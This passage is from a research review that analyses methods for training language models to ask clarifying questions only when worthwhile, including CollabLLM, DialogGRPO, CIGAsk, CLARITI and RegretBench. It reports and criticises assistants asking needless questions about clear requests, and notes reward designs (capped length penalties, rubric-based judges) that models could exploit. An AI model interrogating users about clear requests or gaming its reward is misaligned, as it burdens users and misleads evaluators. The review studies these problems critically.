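Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that task performance improved by 18.5% and interactivity by 46.3%. These are relative gains of the online DPO version over the baseline, averaged across the tasks. In absolute terms, task results rose by 1.8 points for documents, 2.0 for code and 4.0 for mathematics. The mathematics gain is 33 correct answers instead of 25, which could easily be chance, and they report no significance tests. The interactivity average is slightly too high because the mathematics figure compares against the plain model, although Proactive Base scored higher. Using Proactive Base as the mathematics baseline brings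 the average to about 44%.

The interactivity gains are much larger than the gains in task results, but harder to interpret. The paper has only one rubric for interactivity, and its top mark goes to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". If that rubric also supplied the training reward, as seems likely, Wu and colleagues trained the model to ask questions that a judge would score highly, then measured its improvement with the same rubric. Task results don't have this problem, because they come from a comparison with a reference.

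The most informative comparison removes the simulated future from CollabLLM's reward. On the document task, Wu and colleagues trained versions on the helpfulness of the immediate reply, on its task result, and on the full score of the conversation up to that reply. All three did worse than the versions that looked one, two or three exchanges ahead. The full score has the same components as CollabLLM's reward, so the difference between those versions comes from looking ahead. This supports the claim that judging replies too early holds models back, at least on this task, although none of the immediate rewards came from human raters.

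### Questions about clear requests

The paper's only direct count of the questions a model asks comes from a test separate from its interactivity measure. Wu and colleagues used Abg-CoQA, a dataset of questions about text passages, to test the online DPO model they had trained on coding. Chen, Sun and colleagues also used this dataset for ACT. Human annotators had labeled each question in it as ambiguous or clear.

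| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions (%) | Asked about clear questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 9.6 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8 | 27.7 |

The model learned to ask selectively, even on a kind of task it had never seen in training. Its rate of asking was 25 points higher on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, compared with a gap of 7 points for Llama before the training and 11 for GPT-4o.

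Even so, CollabLLM asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the clear questions, and most questions in the test are clear. The paper doesn't report the proportions, but its F1 scores fit a test in which about one question in eight or nine is ambiguous. On that estimate, roughly four out of five of CollabLLM's clarification questions were about something that people considered clear. This is why its average F1 score for asking and answering, 55.1, was slightly below GPT-4o's 56.6, even though its average accuracy on the two kinds of question was higher.

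Low agreement between annotators showed that the labels are unreliable, so some of these questions may have been justified. Microsoft, whose researchers worked on CollabLLM, says that training in simulated conversations can teach models "when to ask questions". The Abg-CoQA result supports the weaker claim that models get better at choosing when to ask but still ask too often.

### 201 people writing documents

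Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with help from one of three anonymous assistants: Base, Proactive Base or CollabLLM. They picked a topic and wrote notes about it, then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. They rated the experience every three exchanges, and at the end rated the document and the whole interaction, all from 1 to 10.

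CollabLLM did best on every measure the paper reports. Its documents averaged 8.5. Of its users, 56.9% gave their document a top rating, compared with 39.3% for Base, and 63.8% found CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for Base. Ratings for Base fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings for the other two assistants rose. CollabLLM users finished 10.4% faster than Base users and 15.6% faster than Proactive Base users, and the second gap counts against simple prompting. CollabLLM and Proactive Base both asked questions, but one Proactive Base user complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

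Each comparison involves only two of the three groups, so it includes far fewer than 201 people. The percentages above are consistent with 58 people in the CollabLLM group and 61 in the Base group. If the assistants were equally good, a difference in top ratings as large as the reported one would arise by chance about 5.5% of the time with groups of that size. For engagement, the figure is about 2%. The 17.6% increase in satisfaction reported in the abstract matches the difference between 56.9% and 39.3%, so it is probably an increase of 17.6 percentage points in the share of people giving top ratings, not a 17.6% increase in the average rating.

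The design of the study also favored an assistant that asks. Participants had answered at least six questions about their topic before the conversation began, so they had answers ready. They were told not to paste in all their notes at once and to make a real effort to engage with the assistant, for example by answering its questions. Everyone had to complete eight exchanges, so nobody could save time by accepting an early draft. These conditions would not apply to someone who wants a quick email.

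Participants judged their own documents, without independent readers. Nobody assessed whether individual questions were necessary, though one CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information. The study gives decent evidence that people willing to collaborate on a piece of writing like this kind of assistant, but little evidence about ordinary requests.

### Noise, cost and inflated scores

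Comparing different replies to the same conversation does much to solve the credit problem, but three simulated futures are a small sample. Suppose that a question leads to a correct program 60% of the time and an immediate answer does so 30% of the time. With three futures for each, the question leads to more correct programs in 65% of comparisons and fewer in 12%. The rest are ties, which the length and interactivity scores decide. With ten futures each, the question would lead to more correct programs in nearly 90% of comparisons, but this would take more than three times as much computation.

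Simulation already takes a lot of computation. Scoring one reply takes up to 12 generated messages, six from the user simulator and six from the assistant, plus the judging. The offline training data contain about 7,500 turns, so even with two candidate replies per turn, Wu and colleagues would need up to 179,000 messages to score them. Online training adds more. The short window limits the computation, but it also misses any benefit that arrives after two further exchanges, so an assistant that needs three answers from the user before it can write any code gets no credit for the code.

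A reward for whole conversations can also encourage models to prolong them. Simply adding up a score for every turn would reward longer conversations more. CollabLLM scores each conversation once and deducts points for length. This should prevent the problem, but the deduction is small compared with the interactivity score. If the judge's three levels correspond to 0, 0.5 and 1, moving up one level adds half a point. In the code and mathematics tasks, where $\lambda$ is 0.0005, it takes 1,000 extra tokens to cancel that gain. For documents, where $\lambda$ is 0.0001, it takes 5,000. A clarification question and its answer might take 60 tokens, for a deduction of 0.03 points or less. If the judge finds the question relevant, asking it raises the reward even when the answer changes nothing.

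The cap on the deduction creates another loophole. In the code and mathematics tasks, the deduction reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens, so making a conversation longer than that adds no further penalty. In the mathematics conversations, the assistant's turns alone averaged more than 2,000 tokens.

In practice, CollabLLM used fewer tokens per conversation than either baseline, and the online DPO version used 8% to 18% fewer than Proactive Base. These incentives are more likely to produce short, needless questions, which is consistent with the results on Abg-CoQA. Wu and colleagues could check this by training a version without the interactivity score and counting how often it questions clear requests. If it did so far less often, the judge would be responsible for the needless questions.

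### Multi-turn data without a simulated future

Simulation takes a lot of resources, so a developer might hope to get the same benefit by adding longer conversations to ordinary training. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several variants of DPO that compare whole conversations, including DMPO, M-DPO and M-KTO. Other researchers keep the training method and change only the data.

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, did this with Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish the data as well as the model. They took real opening messages from WildChat, used each as the last turn of a conversation, and had GPT-4.1 write the earlier user turns. Some of these were paraphrases, as if the user was unhappy with the previous reply, and others were related questions. For preference training, a strong model such as GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred replies and a weaker one wrote the rejected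 replies.

A judge compared the model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request asked alone. A score of 50% means the longer conversation did no harm. Adding 10,000 of these conversations to SFT raised the score from 30.1% to 42.9%, but accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 81.3% to 76.7%. Adding them to the DPO data raised the score from 35.0% to 41.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. With 20,000 conversations, half of them from models talking to themselves, the score reached 44.2%.

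These gains are large for a small amount of data, but they have little to do with grounding. Every final request in the test is complete on its own, so there is nothing to clarify, and the main results don't count questions or any other grounding acts. Models can't learn the value of asking from the training conversations either, because GPT-4.1 wrote the user turns independently of the assistant's replies, so the user's next turn would not respond to a question from the assistant. In the conversations that models had with themselves, the simulated users amended their instructions, asked for clarification or built on what the assistant had said, so the user again did most of the checking.

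*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward model. Comparing two long conversations takes human annotators a lot of time, so most preference datasets contain single exchanges, or conversations that differ only in the last reply. A reward model trained on such data learns little about consistency across turns. Li and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant in pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, a hidden instruction made every assistant reply a little worse, for example by ignoring a constraint or contradicting an earlier turn. They then trained a reward model on 31,000 such pairs and about 73,000 ordinary ones.

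The new reward model then chose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those produced with a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidates. Gemini had also written the extra pairs, so some of the improvement may come from using the same model as writer and judge. Li and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the new reward, and their reported tests don't count grounding acts.

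MUSIC could still affect grounding, depending on how the better conversation in each pair handles a vague request. If Gemini answers vague requests immediately, as most assistants do, both conversations will contain answers, and the reward model will learn to prefer the better answer. To teach it the value of asking, Li and colleagues would need pairs in which one assistant asks a question and the other guesses. The user would have to know the answer to that question, and the result would have to depend on it.

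## Can a model learn to ask only when it is worth it?

Training on whole conversations made CollabLLM ask more, but it also asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the questions that people considered clear. A useful assistant has to weigh what it would learn from a question against the user's trouble in answering it. Designers of interactive software treated this as a decision under uncertainty long before language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) cites Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles for software that shares control with its user, which include allowing for "uncertainty about a user's goals" and using "dialog to resolve key uncertainties" when it is worth the trouble.

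### When a question pays for itself

M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the improvement it should bring to the final result:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the question, $o$ is the user's answer, and $U(y)$ is how useful the result $y$ would be to the user. The first term is the highest usefulness the assistant can expect to achieve after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the highest it can expect to achieve if it acts now. Asking makes sense when $V$ is greater than $c$, the burden the question places on the user.

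In the football example, a guess is right 60% of the time and asking first raises this to 90%, so $V$ is 0.3. The question is worth asking if the inconvenience to the user is less than 0.3 of the value of a right answer. The question is worth far less if the user would notice a wrong guess and could easily correct it.

Both numbers are hard to get. The model has to predict $V$ before it hears the answer, and a developer has to choose $c$ because nobody can observe it directly. Zhang, Knox and Choi's labels favor the direct answer in ties, which sets $c$ just above zero.

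Applying the rule to one question at a time can also give the wrong result. Suppose someone asks for "the budget report" and four files fit equally well, one for each combination of two departments and two years. A guess is right 25% of the time, knowing the department raises this to 50%, and knowing the year as well raises it to 100%. If each question carries a penalty of 0.3, the first doesn't seem worth asking because it adds only 0.25. But the two questions together add 0.75, which is more than their combined penalty of 0.6. A model has to consider the second question before it can tell that the first is worth asking.

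### Giving a model permission to ask

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may ask. Zhang and colleagues tested this on VagueBench, which removes known information from real queries. They added this sentence to the system prompt: "When you think it is necessary, you may ask the user a question." They also limited the model to one question at a time. Qwen3.5-27B then asked on 38.4% of the intent-vague queries, up from 1.6%, and on 47.2% of the fully vague ones, up from 2.0%. But it also asked on 42.8% of the complete queries, up from 1.6%. The prompt made the model ask more often without teaching it when a question was necessary. Similarly, a prompt that Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 raised its rate of follow-ups well above the human rate.

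Spending more computation on planning the questions didn't help. Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that does this, raised the rate of asking to about 60% on vague queries but also to 56.4% on complete ones. On complete queries, its score for covering what the user wanted fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

Other tests of prompting gave similar results. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B questions about financial tables from the PACIFIC dataset and let it choose at each step whether to clarify or answer. It asked about 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones, which is worse than asking at random. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, a test of 22 models that work with images. Its tasks are impossible without help from the user, for example because a block hides the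 object in the picture. Hints in the prompt made the models request help more often, but their accuracy rose only to 25.8%, on average no better than chance. In 16% of cases they kept making requests until they reached the step limit.

ProactiveBench also replaced the sensible requests with nonsense, such as "Rewind the video" in a task about a sketch. One model chose the nonsensical requests 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the sensible ones. A high rate of asking can therefore result from guessing.

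### Comparing questions on a graph

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is a training method called DialogGRPO. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. DialogGRPO compares several possible questions at the same point in a conversation. The researchers generate all the conversations beforehand, so the method needs no simulated user during training.

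In one of their examples, the user types only "Palo Alto Japanese food". This person wants restaurant recommendations near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a head, preferably with a private room. The method builds a graph of the ways a conversation could uncover these facts:

1. The graph starts from whatever the first message reveals.
2. GLM-5.1, a strong model that can see which facts are still missing, writes several candidate questions.
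3. A simulated user answers each one. An answer with new facts leads to a new point on the graph. A question that uncovers nothing stays in the comparison as a bad example.
4. Conversations that have uncovered the same facts meet at the same point, so asking about budget and then area ends up in the same place as asking about area and then budget.
5. A path ends when nothing is missing, when a language model judges that the assistant knows enough, or when the conversation reaches its maximum length.

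The reward for a question $e$ combines what it leads to and what it uncovers at once:

$$R(e) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_k - \lambda L_k\big) + \alpha \min(n_e, \delta)$$

The first part averages over $K$ paths that continue from the question. $F_k$ is how well the assistant's knowledge at the end of path $k$ covers what the user wanted, $L_k$ is the number of questions in the path, and $\lambda$ is a penalty per question. The second part adds $\alpha$ for each of the $n_e$ new facts, up to a limit of $\delta$. A question that uncovers nothing gets the average future value of the questions at that point, minus $\lambda$.

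Training then rescales the rewards at each point, so that a question's advantage $A$ is how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average, with negative values for rewards below it. The model learns to imitate every candidate question with weight $e^{A/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a question one standard deviation above average gets a weight of 2.7, and a question one standard deviation below gets 0.37.

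The table shows how often each version of Qwen3.5-27B asked, followed by the coverage of its final answers. The SFT version imitates only the highest-scoring paths through the graph.

| Version | Intent-vague | Fully vague | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% / 0.49 | 2.0% / 0.38 | 1.6% / 0.58 |
| Prompt | 38.4% / 0.52 | 47.2% / 0.50 | 42.8% / 0.59 |
| SFT | 82.0% / 0.60 | 85.6% / 0.63 | 6.4% / 0.71 |
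| DialogGRPO | 88.4% / 0.64 | 91.2% / 0.67 | 5.2% / 0.74 |

DialogGRPO separates vague queries from complete ones far better than any prompt. Its questions are also better, uncovering 0.76 to 0.87 missing facts each on average, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for the prompted model. But ordinary fine-tuning already achieved most of this improvement. Comparing questions raised the rate of asking on vague queries by about six percentage points, and on complete queries it led to only three fewer needless questions out of 250.

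Coverage scores rose by 0.16 on complete queries, where the trained model almost never asked questions, so training must also have taught it to write answers that suit the metric. Scores rose by 0.15 on intent-vague queries, so the questions the model asked there didn't narrow the gap with complete queries, which was 0.09 before training and 0.10 afterwards. On fully vague queries the gap shrank from 0.20 to 0.07, so asking clearly helped there. By the decision rule, many of the questions about intent-vague queries were probably not worth asking, because the model could already guess the task from the details.

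A comparison on a smaller model supports the same conclusion. On intent-vague queries, Llama 3.1 8B trained with CollabLLM asked 3.2% of the time and its answers scored 0.59. Trained with DialogGRPO, it asked 76.6% of the time and its answers scored 0.61. On fully vague queries the difference in scores was larger, with DialogGRPO at 0.49 and CollabLLM at 0.37.

The restraint on complete queries more likely comes from where the paths end than from the comparison within groups. The endings teach the model to answer once it knows enough, which would also explain why fine-tuning on the best paths was nearly as selective. Zhang and colleagues credit the comparison, arguing that when every question at some point would uncover little, the method suppresses asking without an explicit threshold. But under the formula, if all the questions are equally useless, each has an advantage of zero and a weight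 of 1, so training still teaches the model to ask them. As the paper describes the method, each group contains only questions, so a question is never compared with an immediate answer.

### Putting a price on the decision

Training can also reward a model for asking, but less than for answering correctly. The ProactiveBench experiment did this with GRPO, training two small image models on about 27,000 examples. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a request for help earns $r$ and a wrong answer earns 0. A model with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by answering, so it should ask whenever its confidence $p$ is below the threshold $r$.

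The Decoder reports that the trained models reached 37.4% and 38.6% accuracy, ahead of all 22 models in the original test. One improved from 12.4% to 55.6% on a type of task that was not in its training. When the researchers rewarded a request as much as a correct answer, the model requested help constantly and its accuracy fell to 5.4%. The threshold explains this, because at $r = 1$ answering is never the better choice, however confident the model is. A fixed reward also differs from the value of information in the decision rule, because it does not depend on whether the help was useful.

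Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, pays for useful answers and for well-timed questions separately. It uses GRPO with three rewards. The first is the quality of the final answer, measured by its word overlap with the correct one. The second is the information gain of each question:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid h, a, u) - \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid h, a)$$

$P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to the correct answer $y^*$. The first term includes the user's reply $u$ to the question $a$, and the second leaves it out. If the reply raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is 0.59, which the method multiplies by 0.3 for a reward of 0.18.

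In one test, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that lists figures for 2018 and 2019. The untrained model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means and then gives the correct figure for 2019. Only the trained model's question would have much information gain.

Li and colleagues froze the copy so that the model couldn't change the standard used to reward its own questions. When they scored with the model being trained instead, its answer quality fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions.

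The third reward depends on whether human annotators had labelled the request ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | $+\rho$ | $-\rho$ |
| Clear request | $-\rho$ | 0 |

This table also implies a threshold for asking. If a request has probability $q$ of being ambiguous, the average reward is $q\rho - (1-q)\rho$ for asking and $-q\rho$ for answering. The difference is $(3q - 1)\rho$, so asking has the higher average reward when $q$ is above one third. If answering a clear request earned $+\rho$ instead of 0, the threshold would be one half, so leaving out that reward makes the model more likely to ask. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so the real threshold may be somewhat different.

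The next table shows what happened on PACIFIC when Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward from the version based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Rewards | Answer quality | Asked, ambiguous (%) | Asked, clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| No ambiguity reward | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Answer quality only | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

When rewarded only for its final answer, the model asked about fewer than a tenth of the ambiguous requests, although asking about more of them would have improved its answers. It started from a fine-tuned version that never asked in the tests, and reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. The ambiguity reward works because it also penalises the model for not asking. Without this reward, its questions failed about twice as often. Sometimes the model wrote a plausible user reply as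 well as the question, or restated the request without asking anything.

The labels are the method's main limitation. Few conversations have human labels for whether a clarifying question was needed, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit the annotators' idea of ambiguity. The labels also don't record how much a mistake would matter.

### Questions that users can answer

The value of a question depends on whether the user knows the answer. To study this, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real software bug reports, let a model question a simulated user who had the full report, and passed the replies to a separate coding agent. The agent's patch succeeded if it passed the project's tests.

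A typical bug reporter can share an error message but may know nothing about the program's internal state. The researchers found that as the agent asked more questions, the full report could answer a smaller share of them, and the agent's success levelled off. They also estimated that error messages were the most important kind of missing information, but the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

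They used these findings to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before the coding agent starts. Its reward has four equal parts:

- **Non-redundancy.** The questions shouldn't ask for what the report already contains.
- **Diversity.** They should fit this report, and shouldn't repeat each other or follow a template.
- **Answerability.** The full report should contain the answers.
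- **Relevance.** They should target the information that the researchers had found to matter most.

A set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward and skips the later checks. Running the coding agent after every set would have been a more direct test, but it would have taken far too much compute for training.

On 250 shortened reports, the agent solved 22.4% without asking any questions and 41.6% when it had the full report. With GPT-5 asking, it solved 35.6% after an average of 5.1 questions, and with CLARITI it solved 36.8% after an average of 3.0 questions. The two success rates are level, since they differ by only three reports, but CLARITI's questions each added an average of 4.8 percentage points of success, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5's. By the decision rule, CLARITI's questions are worth asking on average if the burden each one puts on the user is less than about a twentieth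 of the value of a solved bug.

Without the answerability reward, the success rate was only 24.4%, even though the model still asked 2.5 questions per report. This is the study's best evidence that useless questions do harm beyond wasting the user's time. Even in the full version, only about 37% of questions were answerable.

This reward does not directly penalize the number of questions. Its components are proportions and averages, which a weak extra question lowers, so the model learns to ask fewer. For one report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked none. However, every report in the test had something missing, so the study doesn't show how often CLARITI would ask questions about a complete one.

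### Users who run out of patience

Another way to represent the burden of asking is to let simulated users leave the conversation. M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to fill in missing details of image descriptions. They took detailed captions, hid between 1 and 15 details and gave the model a short request written from the rest. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the model's final description.

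In one version of the training, the simulated user answered as many questions as there were hidden details. In the other, the user could stop at any point and became more likely to do so as the conversation went on. The researchers expected the second version to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first.

Both versions learned to ask much better questions. When tested with patient users, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, the patient-trained version 78.2% and the impatient-trained version 76.4%. Without asking questions, all three recovered between 13.6% and 18.2%, so the improvement came from the conversation, not better guessing.

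Training with impatient users brought no clear advantage. Even when the test users were impatient, the version trained with impatient users recovered slightly less than the other one (65.9% against 69.1%). The training reward may be responsible, because it counted every hidden detail equally, so the model gained little from asking the important questions first.

The trained models were also bad at deciding when to stop asking questions, and neither had learned to estimate how much was still missing. In training, the number of questions was fixed and asking carried no penalty. A further test let the assistant stop at any point, with a limit of twice as many questions as there were hidden details. With patient users, the patient-trained version asked 1.9 fewer questions than in the fixed test, and the impatient-trained version asked 4.8 fewer. Across the four combinations of model and user,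 recovery fell by an average of 7 to 13 percentage points.

The number of questions is also an incomplete measure of the user's effort. In the fixed tests, the trained models' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and the simulated users' answers were 7 to 10 words longer. A reward that penalizes each question would encourage a model to pack several into one, so the penalty should also reflect how much the user has to read and write.

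### Charging for silence and for excess

A benchmark that looks only at final answers will favour a model that interrogates the user, and one that counts only questions will favour a model that guesses. *One More Turn, Less Regret*, published in July 2026, scores whole conversations instead. Its benchmark, RegretBench, contains ambiguous requests with a list of possible meanings. A simulated user has one of these in mind, and the model can ask up to five questions before answering. The score is

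$$R = \text{success} - \text{cost} - \text{penalties}$$

Success is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. Cost is proportional to the number of tokens the assistant produces. Penalties cover questions that don't help separate the possible meanings, questions asked after the meaning is clear, unhelpful user replies, and failing to commit to an answer by the end. The model therefore loses points both for guessing wrong without asking and for asking too much.

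Some requests are harder than others, so the researchers compare each model with a planner that chooses among the useful questions for that request. Normalised regret expresses the shortfall:

$$\frac{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}}{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{immediate}}}$$

$R_{\text{immediate}}$ is the score for the best immediate answer. A model that matches the planner gets 0, one that matches the best immediate answer gets 1, and one that does worse than that gets more than 1. The table shows results on factual questions with cooperative users.

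| Model | Right meaning (%) | Questions per request | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9 | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.4 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5 | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1 | 0.0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5 | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

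Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning as often as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions, and it scored hardly better than if it had guessed immediately. K2-V2 lost points by asking too little, and K2-Think V2 by asking too much. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, gained less than half as much from asking as the planner did.

Models did worse when clarification was harder. In a product-search version, the best of three models had a normalised regret of 0.99, so its questions brought almost no net benefit. When users gave contradictory replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 questions per request instead of 1.1 and still found the right meaning less often. Written advice about when to ask raised that model's score slightly, from 0.566 to 0.586.

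The token charge is an imperfect measure of the user's effort. K2-Think V2's charge per question was about twelve times GPT-4.1's, which suggests that the benchmark also counts reasoning that the user never reads. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. K2-V2's published score is 0.27, but its success, token charge and penalties imply 0.07, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

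RegretBench's biggest gap is that it contains no clear requests, so a model could do well by asking one sensible question every time, which would irritate users in ordinary use. The researchers also chose each hidden meaning with equal probability, which makes asking look more valuable than it would be if most users meant the same thing, although they did remove requests that had one overwhelmingly likely meaning. They suggest using the score as a training reward, but they would first need to add requests that deserve an immediate answer.

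### Can a developer set the asking rate?

In principle, a developer could increase the penalty for asking until the model asked only as often as users would tolerate. Zhang and colleagues write that settings in the reward control how often their model asks and that developers should adjust them to the application. They don't report results for other settings, and the penalty $\lambda$ seems to affect only the choice between questions.

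Li and colleagues did vary a setting, $\rho$. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the model asked about 68.1% of ambiguous requests and 17.5% of clear ones. At 0.3 the rates were 87.3% and 26.0%, and at 0.5 they fell to 78.9% and 18.8%. On this evidence, a developer couldn't use $\rho$ to control how often the model asks. The threshold of one third doesn't depend on $\rho$, so there was no strong reason to expect a steady rise. Each result also comes from a single training run, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

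The starting model mattered more than $\rho$. Li and colleagues trained four models on PACIFIC with the same reward settings. About 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous, so we can estimate how many of each model's clarifying questions were about clear requests.

| Starting model | Asked, ambiguous (%) | Asked, clear (%) | Share of questions about clear requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
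| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 17.9 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3 | 26.0 | 61 |
| Zephyr-7B | 71.2 | 4.4 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3 | 3.1 | 17 |

The reward can't have set these rates by itself, since Qwen2.5-7B asked more than eight times as many questions as Gemma on clear requests. The simulated user also affects how often a model asks. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a small model that often contradicted the user's real intention, Qwen2.5-7B asked questions on only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. A model can reasonably ask less when replies are unreliable, but here the unreliable replies came from the simulator, and real users might have answered well.

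How often a model asks can also change with the kind of request. Zhang and colleagues tested DialogGRPO-trained models on AmbigQA's factual questions without further training. Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, compared with about 90% of VagueBench's vague queries. Gemma 3 27B asked on 34.4% of the ambiguous questions. Both had started at 1.1%. If about 60% of AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous, the published F1 scores imply that Qwen also asked on roughly 11% of the clear questions and Gemma on about 29%. The models kept some of their tendency to ask, but little of their ability to tell when a question was ambiguous. They had learned to notice the gaps VagueBench creates by deleting words, and a question such as "Who played Annie?" has no words missing.

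A more direct approach would be to give the model an input that sets how heavily a question counts against it. SGP, one of the methods Li and colleagues use for comparison, lets a developer steer the model with a cost coefficient. They report only one set of results for it on PACIFIC, where it asked a question in response to 42.9% of ambiguous requests and 20.6% of clear ones, so their comparison doesn't show how closely the asking rate follows the coefficient.

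Developers would also have to know how many of their users' requests are vague. If one query in ten were vague, about a third of the trained Qwen3.5-27B's questions would be needless, even though it asks about only 5.2% of complete queries. If half were vague, in line with Zhang and colleagues' estimate for real queries, only about one question in eighteen would be needless, but the model would reply to nearly half of all first messages with a question. Whether people would put up with so many questions depends on how much each one burdens them. The researchers chose the penalties for questions in these rewards themselves, rather than measuring that burden in users.

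## Do the remedies work with real people, and do they restore grounding?

In nearly all the training methods, another language model plays the user who answers the model's questions, and some of these simulated users are more helpful than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, removes part of each task, and its simulated user supplies exactly the missing text when the agent asks. The simulated user in *AskToAct* (2025) answers honestly from the full task description, but takes only one question at a time and admits what it doesn't know. The prompt in *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) tells the simulator to make little effort and, when it plays someone who knows little about the subject, to let some false statements pass. All three simulators are given the full request or a reference answer, whereas real users may not have decided what they want or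 may not bother to type it out.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark about flights and shop orders. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, with success rates of up to 77.8%. Simulators gave more specific details in each message than people did and rarely complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

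When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on a sample of 50 tasks.

They also found that people often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check, which looks at the final state of a database. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Later audits found faults in some of the tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. But methods that reward a question based on its eventual result often depend on an automatic check, so they can reward or penalize the wrong questions even if the simulated user is realistic.

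Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A developer therefore can't correct for the simulator by subtracting a fixed number of points from the agent's score.

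### Planning with someone who knows more than the records

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested how people respond when an agent has to ask them for missing facts. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records. An operator knows a few facts about the day that the records lack, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. The agent can question the operator, run an optimisation program and submit a plan, which it can revise up to twice if the operator rejects it.

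Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of replies from a simulated operator with an ordinary prompt. The simulator nearly always supplied the reason a plan was wrong, whereas an agent told only "that won't work" has to find out why. People's replies were also shorter, at 24 characters against the simulator's 35, not counting spaces and punctuation.

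The 43% may not hold for real dispatchers. The participants weren't experts, read the hidden facts from on-screen notes, and were told to answer only questions about a specific object, such as one vehicle. In WildChat, most users who retried a request did give some feedback, though not necessarily the missing fact.

People also made the agent's job easier. Its first plan was impossible to carry out in 33% of sessions with people, compared with 48.5% of runs with the simulator. After revisions, the rates were 7.6% and 6.1%.

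### Finding the facts that matter

Some hidden facts change the best plan and others make no difference. To tell them apart, Tang and colleagues calculate each fact's regret, the loss that an agent risks by planning without knowing whether the fact is true:

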